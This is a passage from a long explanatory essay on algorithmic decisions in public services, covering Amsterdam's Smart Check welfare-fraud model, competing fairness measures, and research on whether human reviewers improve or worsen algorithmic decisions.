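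The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. A flagged application was not automatically refused, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments might arrive late.

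Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. But it trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could pick up any prejudice among the investigators. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

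Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who gave no cause for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

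The model treated Dutch applicants worse on one measure, the reliability of its flags, and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure can understate the risk to an innocent person. Here it shows a gap of 4 percentage points, while innocent non-Dutch applicants were 18 percentage points more likely than innocent Dutch applicants to face an investigation.

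The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

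To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. Among cases that did not deserve investigation, it did the reverse. The gap on the chosen measure almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often a flag was correct grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for.

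The theorems rule out perfect equality on certain combinations of measures, but a poor model can improve on several at once, for instance with better data. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The Amsterdam figures show only that this particular correction made some results worse.

In 2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 applications in a pilot where flags had real consequences. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. It was also biased in the opposite direction from before. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

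Suspicious cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the threshold was probably too low and the model flagged too many people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications. The accounts disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, as Lighthouse Reports writes, nobody can say whether the model was more biased than the people it replaced.

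In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Unlike the Australian officials behind Robodebt, Amsterdam's officials ran a serious test and acted on an unwelcome result. Smart Check shows that a good result on old cases may not hold for new ones, which is one reason to keep measuring after launch. It is a poor example of a conflict between efficiency and fairness, because the model failed on both. The city's comparison was incomplete. When it dropped the model, it returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has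 repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. An agency that compares designs A, B and C should include its existing process in the table.

### Who should set the weights?

Officials made most of the value choices in Amsterdam, including the definition of fairness. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved the project. Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, led the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, objected that officials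 were informing the council instead of asking it.

Officials know the law and the practical limits, but they also answer for budgets and backlogs, which gives them a reason to favour efficiency. The people affected know about hardships that no database records, such as the strain of waiting for rent money during an investigation. Researchers have developed ways to give them a say. In *value-sensitive design*, designers identify the people a technology will affect and consider their values throughout the design. WeBuildAI, a framework that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed with an American food-donation charity, involves these people more directly. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of how they would distribute donations, and the system then used these models to cast votes on where each donation should go.

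WeBuildAI gives participants direct influence over individual decisions, while the Participation Council could only advise. But someone still has to choose who takes part and how much each group's vote counts, which amounts to setting weights again. A method for combining preferences about how to run a system also has no obvious place for people who oppose having the system at all, as the Participation Council did. Fish and Stark propose four aims for designers who put values into formal models: value fidelity, appropriate accuracy, value legibility and "value contestation". They expect the groups that a model affects to keep disagreeing about what its values mean.

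Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would leave these questions to democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he warns that if policymakers do not specify a system's goals, the people who build the model may do it for them, sometimes by choosing whatever is technically convenient. He says something similar happened when hospitals began to allocate donated organs by algorithm. The change prioritised maximising total benefit over other moral considerations, with little public awareness or debate.

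Elected bodies have the best claim to authority in public services. But a majority may care little about a small or unpopular group, and ministers defended Robodebt for years. For the housing agency, elected representatives could sensibly set the minimum standards in public, including the largest acceptable gap between groups. Claimants would help decide which harms to measure, and would have a right to a published answer if the agency rejected their advice. Officials would then choose among the designs that meet those standards.

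### Can one scale hold every value?

Some people object that values such as liberty, dignity and speed have no common scale. Dai and Xiao cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that fundamental human values are plural and sometimes impossible to reconcile. On this view, design B's total of 0.70 is as meaningless as the sum of a temperature and a distance.

One reply is that an agency has to choose anyway. If it picks B over C, it accepts a somewhat worse result for eligible claimants in return for faster decisions, even if it never writes down a weight. Another is that floors and the Pareto front need no common scale, because they compare each value only with itself.

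Surveys can sometimes show how people make such trade-offs. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The respondents considered even short detention a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them before trial. The answers might differ with other questions or respondents, but they are directly relevant to where a court should set its threshold.

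A more difficult objection comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whom Narayanan quotes at length. Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank values in the abstract, because how much they want of one depends on how much of another they must give up. An official may rate accuracy above speed in general and still refuse to wait six months for a slightly more accurate decision. If Lindblom is right, asking a committee for weights before it has seen any designs will produce numbers that its members don't really believe. The agency should first show them the consequences of designs A, B and C, such as how many families would wrongly go without rent money and how long everyone would wait. The committee should discuss these consequences before setting any weights, and the agency should reopen the weights when the options change.

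### Can an agency game several metrics?

Goodhart's law still applies to each metric when a system is judged on several. The housing agency could improve its score for equal treatment by wrongly refusing more office workers until they fare as badly as shift workers. Dai and Xiao answer that conflicting metrics make such shortcuts harder. Here, the score for correct treatment would fall and reveal the problem. They also cite evidence from machine learning that training a model on conflicting objectives can help it perform better on new data, because it cannot rely on quirks that serve only one of them. But that evidence concerns models in training, and a manager with a bonus at stake can look for weaknesses that no training process would find.

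*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that someone can make a risk score appear calibrated by ignoring relevant information, and that the scores and outcomes alone won't reveal this. It compares this to redlining, the historical practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. If the housing agency gave every claimant the average risk of her district, for example, the scores could be perfectly calibrated, but careful claimants in poor districts would come under suspicion because of their neighbours. To detect this, an auditor would need to see what information the agency had left out.

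The agency could also make its form so hard to complete that many eligible people give up. Its efficiency score would improve, and the other two scores might not change, because people who never file a claim do not appear in the data. Using several metrics leaves fewer ways to game the system, but an agency also needs evidence from outside it, such as interviews with people who abandoned their claims.

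### Is fairness research asking the right question?

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks that much of the field has focused on the wrong thing. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. In Kentucky, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial helped white defendants more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were biased. Nobody could have discovered this by testing the algorithm.

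Comparisons between groups can also distract from whether a system should exist. Even if COMPAS had made equal errors for Black and white defendants, people could still question whether a court may lock someone up for crimes they have not committed. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no company that has let independent researchers check whether its software predicts job performance. When journalists tested one product that rated applicants by video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Software like this could pass a bias audit by treating every group equally badly. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, a form of unequal treatment that an audit of a single product cannot show.

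He still supports measurement. He regards fairness metrics as signs that something may be wrong with the whole system, and opposes using them as constraints for a model to satisfy. He credits the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a recruitment tool that was biased against women. He also calls for more research on costs that people seldom quantify, including those of human review and appeals.

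Smart Check supports much of this. After the city made the model satisfy a fairness measure, the bias came back in another form, but the city found the problem through the same kind of measurement and so had grounds to stop. But Narayanan's distinction between diagnosis and constraint may be too sharp for a public agency. A minimum standard for equal treatment is a constraint, and without one officials could note a large disparity and carry on.

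His criticism applies more strongly to the list of options. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* quotes Hilde Weerts, who suggests that preventing fraud might be better than optimising a system for detecting it. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money on helping additional people than on predicting more accurately who needs help most. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

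## Why should a person stand between an algorithm and its decision?

People who want a human checkpoint usually give one of four reasons: a person may notice what the model misses, a claimant deserves to be considered as an individual, somebody has to answer for the decision, and the claimant must be able to contest it. These reasons call for different people at different points in the process, so an agency needs to know which it is relying on.

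### Noticing the broken leg

According to the argument from accuracy, an official should see a case before the decision takes effect because she will sometimes be right where the model is wrong. The model uses only the data its designers gave it, but some cases depend on a fact outside those data. An official can recognise such a fact and work out what follows from it.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero. At the housing agency, the equivalent might be a warehouse that closed last week while the payroll records still show a wage.

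Meehl's book is better known for its case against relying on human judgement. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retraces that argument and the evidence since. Meehl compared statistical rules with expert judgement on questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The rules seldom did worse than the experts and often did much better.

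The earliest study he found dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by giving them one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Burgess then compared his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's method was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted a violation. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left some cases uncertain.

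Recht also reports two later reviews that pooled many such comparisons, by Grove and colleagues (2000) and Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006):

| Review | Comparisons | Rule better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 claimants have identical records and 70 of them are eligible. Calling all 100 eligible gives 70 correct answers, and no rule that uses only those records can do better. An official who can't tell the claimants apart and calls 70 eligible and 30 ineligible will on average get 58 right (49 of the eligible claimants and 9 of the others).

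The same holds for probabilities. If a share *q* of the group is eligible and the forecaster gives everyone a probability *p*, the squared error, a common penalty, averages *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, the group's eligibility rate.

The calculation assumes that the official and the rule use the same information. That assumption fails in a case like the broken leg, where the official knows a relevant fact that the rule leaves out. Meehl accepted that experts might spot such cases, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right to call a case different, and to ignore them if the table still did better.

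The housing agency could run this test on its overrides. Suppose an officer decides to pay some of the refused claimants, and a share *s* of those she pays are eligible. Each correct override prevents *c* units of harm, the weight given to a wrongful refusal, and each mistaken one adds 1 unit. Her overrides reduce harm overall when *sc* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means *s* must exceed 1/(1 + *c*). More than half of them must be correct if *c* is 1, but anything above a sixth is enough if *c* is 5.

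Even an officer who overrode refusals at random would meet that standard with *c* at 5, because 42% of the claimants refused at the threshold of 60 are eligible. This would only show that the threshold is too low. Raising it to 80 would release 550 claimants, of whom 55% are eligible, and take none of the officers' time. If an officer overrides a similar number of refusals, more than 55% of the claimants she releases must be eligible before the agency can credit her judgement.

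Experiments on whether reviewers manage this have been discouraging. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) cites field studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made it less accurate. He also mentions that in 2018, under pressure from residents, the American city of Flint gave up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer of them.

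Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and someone also had to observe a patient and record what mattered before any rule could use it. Language models can now extract facts from letters and case notes, so fewer facts are out of a model's reach, but someone still has to find out what the records don't show, such as that the warehouse closed. The broken-leg argument is therefore a stronger reason to have an officer telephone the claimant than to have one study the same payroll data as the model.

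An agency also cannot take an officer's skill for granted. Recht warns that people who defer to software all day can lose their expertise. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals develop expertise by interacting with each other, and that a confident-looking score may discourage them from asking a colleague. If Banks is right, an officer who works alone with a screen will slowly lose the skill the agency keeps her for.

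### The scatter between officials

Officials also disagree with each other. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that they found a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy at an insurance company, and 43% between adjusters valuing the same claim. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal courts in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

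Noise adds to error in the same way as *bias*, the amount by which judgements are wrong on average. If error means the average squared distance from the truth, it equals bias² + noise². Suppose a claimant works 30 hours a week, and one officer estimates 20 and another 40. Their bias is zero and their noise is 10, so the error is 100. Software that always estimates 34 has a bias of 4, no noise and an error of 16.

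Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, sees great promise in government agencies' use of algorithms, though he accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination in its data or in the outcome it predicts. Giving people more discretion can also make decisions less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer binding on judges. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply and in some places almost doubled.

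But consistency is worth less than the equation implies when the shared error is serious. The software that outputs 34 will overstate the hours of every claimant like this one, with no chance that a different officer will decide otherwise. Robodebt's averaging formula, for example, had no noise. A human checkpoint brings some noise back, because the warehouse worker's rent may depend on which officer opens her file. The agency should accept that noise only if its officers correct enough of the model's errors to make up for it.

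### Consideration as an individual

A claimant could accept all these numbers and still object to a formula deciding her case. She might say that the state should consider her own conduct and circumstances, whereas using a model means judging her by what happened to other people with similar records. On this view, a person should decide because considering someone as an individual takes a mind that can grasp what the decision means for her, and software has no such mind.

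The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quoted, made a similar complaint in 1942. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later gave a strong reply, that if every patient were unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, because they too rely on what happened to other patients. An officer who distrusts irregular pay because of three bad cases last year is also using statistics, but from a small sample.

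Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual case for replacing flawed humans overlooks. Huq doubts that having a human decide helps the person being judged. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank her within minutes, discuss her failings in front of strangers and dislike her. An impersonal decision might leave her with more dignity. Huq also finds the word "dignity" ambiguous, citing a survey that found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions.

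Some claimants hope for mercy, an exception that no rule requires. Huq argues that nobody has a right to mercy, so it cannot support a right to a human decision. This is correct, but a legislature may still want officials to be able to make exceptions, which is impossible if every official is removed.

Huq accepts that statistical evidence is a poor basis for holding someone responsible for a past act. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had shown one, whereas the owner's statistic would be the same whatever the screen showed. Penalties based on such a statistic cannot deter anyone, because people's own behaviour does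 not affect the evidence against them.

Robodebt used average income as evidence of debt, although the average was the same whichever fortnights a person had worked in. But software can check payslips for the actual fortnights, and human officials had relied on averages too. An agency that accuses people of something therefore owes them individual evidence, whether a person or software weighs it.

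The remaining reason is that people want a person to listen to them. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggests that people are more willing to accept an outcome when they feel an official has treated them fairly, though Huq notes that other scholars have challenged this evidence. He suspects that the wish for a human listener may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which could fade as people grow up with machines. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, interprets him as wanting better decisions from both humans and machines.

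Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed both to produce accurate decisions and to protect dignity. He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the loop. His proposal keeps more of the original idea than Huq's does, because a better-calibrated score doesn't help a claimant whose complaint is that nobody would listen to her.

### Someone who can answer for it

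When a decision does harm, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and, where appropriate, take the blame. Software cannot take blame, and if it decides alone, its developers can deny responsibility because they never saw the case, and officials because they did not decide it. Putting a named person between the software and each decision seems to ensure that someone can be held responsible.

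The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven worked out what such a person would need in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. They set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
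- *Tracing*: its actions lead back to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

If a hospital stay is a good reason to give a claimant more time, the agency's system meets the tracking condition in this respect only if hospital patients get more time. It meets the tracing condition if, for instance, the head of the benefits section knows how the model treats irregular pay and accepts responsibility for it.

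Neither condition requires a person to review individual cases. A well-designed system might satisfy both without such review, and an officer who approves whatever appears on her screen satisfies neither. The account also doesn't specify whose reasons a system should respond to. Robodebt responded quite well to the government's wish to recover money but hardly at all to recipients' reasons for keeping theirs. The Royal Commission could trace the scheme to senior people who knew a good deal about its flaws, which helped establish responsibility afterwards but had not protected anyone.

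The anthropologist Madeleine Elish raised a more damaging objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that a signal to close a valve had been sent, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators who misread the situation.

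Adding a human checkpoint can create this arrangement where none existed. Suppose the housing agency gives its officer one hour each working day to approve refusals. With 950 refusals and 20 working days, she has about 76 seconds for each. Her name will be on all 400 wrongful refusals, and the agency can truthfully say that a trained official approved every one. Her review was supposed to make somebody answerable, but it shields the people who chose the model, the threshold and her working hours.

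*Humanwashing* describes a related practice in organisations. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means describing human involvement in a way that makes a system look as good as possible and leaves out awkward facts. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, and sometimes a legal one, since certain rights apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. The paper cites Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. It also discusses three problems that Eggert found with meaningful human control over lethal weapons, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility, and sees the same problems in health care and finance.

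*Humanwashing* does not estimate how common the practice is, but it proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" actually do, including how often they override the software. Until someone does that research, the paper's advice is sensible enough. Anyone told that a system has a human in the loop should ask what effect that person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

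An agency could address Elish's objection by giving the officer enough time, information and authority to refuse, so that she would deserve some of the blame for her mistakes. But it would be cheaper, and closer to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for, to name a person responsible for the model and give that person the power to withdraw it.

### A chance to object

The writer Cathy O'Neil describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into the result.

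Cases like this support an argument that starts with the claimant instead of the official. She often knows things about her case that no record contains. Power over her is legitimate only if she can use that knowledge to challenge the decision. A challenge works only if someone can consider reasons the system's designers did not foresee and change the outcome, so she must be able to reach a person. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process. It notes that American proposals for regulating AI have focused largely on rules for whole systems and on checks before use.

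Huq's main objection is that the wrong people may appeal. Wealth, education and confidence may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and some people who appeal will have been correctly refused. Officials cannot easily tell them from people who were wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor. Suppose that a quarter of the housing agency's 400 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with a tenth of the 550 it refused correctly, and that officials decide 80% of each group's appeals correctly. Then 80 eligible claimants and 11 ineligible ones get money. The appeals have done more good than harm, but 320 wrongful refusals still stand.

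Huq also points out that many benefit rules list the facts that count, so a claimant who raises some other fact will lose anyway. If the model lacks relevant information, he would rather have the agency add it for everyone than correct one file at a time. He considers limiting appeals to claimants whose scores fall just beyond the threshold, but doubts that even this would reduce errors. Such a limit would also exclude people like Taylor, because someone whose file contains a stranger's criminal record may score far above the threshold, where the model's results look most certain.

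His preference for repairing the system is sound, but the agency has to learn what needs repair. Appeals are one of the few ways it can learn facts missing from its data. They help repair the system only if someone looks for patterns in them and applies the lessons to other claims. The Australian department did not do this with the Robodebt appeals.

Whether an appeal after a decision is enough depends largely on what happens to the claimant while she waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while disputing the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. By this reasoning, an appeal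 is enough for a delayed refund, but a family that could lose its home needs the chance to object before a refusal takes effect. The quality of the review also matters, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticizes European law for giving no guidance on how to judge it.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the debate about human oversight centres on the wrong person. Researchers ask whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement when using an algorithm. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to that judgement has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it. Banks similarly argues that how well oversight works depends on several relationships, including those with the people affected.

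Research on *recourse* does begin with the affected person, looking for changes she could make to get a different result. The agency could accurately tell the warehouse worker that it would have paid her if her wages had been steadier, but she couldn't act on this because her employer sets her shifts. Useful recourse has to name something within her control, such as sending weekly payslips. Ji values this work but objects that it takes the target as given. A claimant learns how to meet the model's criteria but gets no say in whether steady wages should be one of them.

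Ji's examples mostly concern career and life choices, where a person's goals are still forming. A housing claimant already knows that she wants her rent paid, but the criticism of oversight research also applies to her case. An agency could spend years improving its officers' screens and still leave the income figure the model used out of its refusal letters. Including that figure would be easy, and it would let the claimant, the one person who knows the right figure, point out a mistake.

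### If the reviewers are often wrong

If the housing agency tested its officers and found that they override correct refusals as readily as wrongful ones, the argument from accuracy would fail, at least for officers who look only at the data the model used. They would add noise and delay without improving the decisions.

One reason to involve a person is that people want to be heard. An official who sometimes makes mistakes can still give a claimant a hearing, but the hearing is worth nothing if the official never opened the file. Another reason is that a person can take responsibility for a wrong decision, as doctors and judges do. But once an agency's own tests show that an officer cannot catch the model's errors, the agency cannot fairly blame her for missing them. The responsibility then belongs to whoever chose to rely on her.

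The value of an appeal depends partly on the reviewer's accuracy, because an official who cannot tell a good claim from a bad one will not reliably get the right result. But the power to make an agency produce its evidence is useful even when the agency's reviewers are poor, because a claimant can take that evidence to a court or a newspaper. Two recipients' lawsuits did more to end Robodebt than years of internal review.

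## Do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but she can also overturn decisions it got right. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and reverses 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors. She also reverses 5% of the 950 right ones, which adds 47.5 errors on average. Although she catches most of the algorithm's mistakes, the number of errors rises from 50 to an average of 67.5.

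To reduce the total, she would have to reverse fewer than 30 of the 950 right decisions, or about 3.2%. In general, if the software gets a share *e* of decisions wrong and the reviewer reverses a share *h* of those, she reduces errors only if the share of right decisions she reverses is below *h* × *e*/(1 − *e*). This limit becomes stricter as the software improves:

| Software's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors after this reviewer's check | Share of right decisions she must stay below |
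|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 50 | 67.5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53.5 | 0.6% |

The effect of her review also depends on which decisions she sees. At a threshold of 60, the fictional housing agency's model refuses 950 claims a month, 400 of them wrongly. If the same reviewer checked only these refusals, she would overturn 240 of the wrongful ones and about 28 of the correct ones, so the errors among these claims would fall from 400 to about 188. Her review can also reduce harm while adding errors, because some errors are worse than others. If the 30 errors she corrects in the first example are wrongful refusals and the 47.5 she adds are wrongful payments, her review reduces harm when *c*, the weight of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful payment, is above about 1.6.

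The number of decisions a reviewer changes is weak evidence of whether she helps. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants changed 12% of an AI tool's judgements of student essays. The university takes this as evidence that human oversight is important. But some of those changes may have been mistakes, as about 61% of the reversals in the first example are. Students whose assistants used the tool revised their essays better than students who received feedback written without AI. That is a good reason to give assistants the tool, but it doesn't show that the assistants' changes improved on the tool's judgements.

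### Correcting a mark that is plainly wrong

Organisations that introduce AI assume experts will catch its errors, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this assumption on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026).

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

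The teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair mark when the harsh suggestion appeared to come from a colleague, and about 1.6 points away when it appeared to come from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with about 14% before adjustment. With the lenient suggestion, the gap was about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

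The teachers left much of the error in place whether the suggestion supposedly came from a machine or a colleague. The suggested mark was 3 points from the fair one, and when they believed a colleague had given a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were still off by nearly half as much. Seeing any earlier mark may therefore have mattered more than whether it came from a machine. But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly an 8.

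The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think the label worked mainly through teachers' beliefs about the grader's ability. Their evidence is hard to interpret because they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh one. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications for those marks.

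Earlier experiments did not always find that people defer more to a machine. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared how closely people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert in public-sector decisions, and found no evidence of automation bias. They also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found it in one experiment but not in a later one with Dutch civil servants, who may have been more alert to discrimination after a national scandal over childcare benefits. The Greek results suggest another reason studies disagree, since an experiment that mixed harsh and lenient errors could have missed the effect of the label.

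### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a larger test of whether human overseers stop discrimination by software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

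The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and also decide how much to pay back of a loan they were given. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if an applicant they chose did well.

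About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

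The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the model was biased. This is low, since choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would match the model's advice half the time. The researchers conclude that the main problem was *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias.

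But even this weak influence affected who was successful. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men with otherwise similar characteristics. The fair model's advice removed this preference, while the generic model's advice turned it into a preference for men and also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals earned no more with advice than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. They could take on some of the generic model's bias without gaining from its accuracy because a small push in the same direction on every choice adds up to a bias, while most of the gain in accuracy comes only to someone who usually follows the advice.

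Gaudeul and colleagues also write that overseers overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The professionals' preferences did influence their choices, but about as strongly without a model as with either kind. The fair model therefore neither gave people a new way to discriminate, as some researchers had feared, nor reduced the influence of their existing preferences.

Reviewers can also make fair software less fair. *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by researchers in In-Mind, cites a 2019 study of risk assessment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that people sometimes introduce errors into accurate or fair outputs. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the Joint Research Centre's experiment for the Commission, warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports this warning for overseers without a clear rule about when to override. It did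 not test overseers with such a rule, which the professionals asked for in interviews afterwards.

### Counting the same evidence twice

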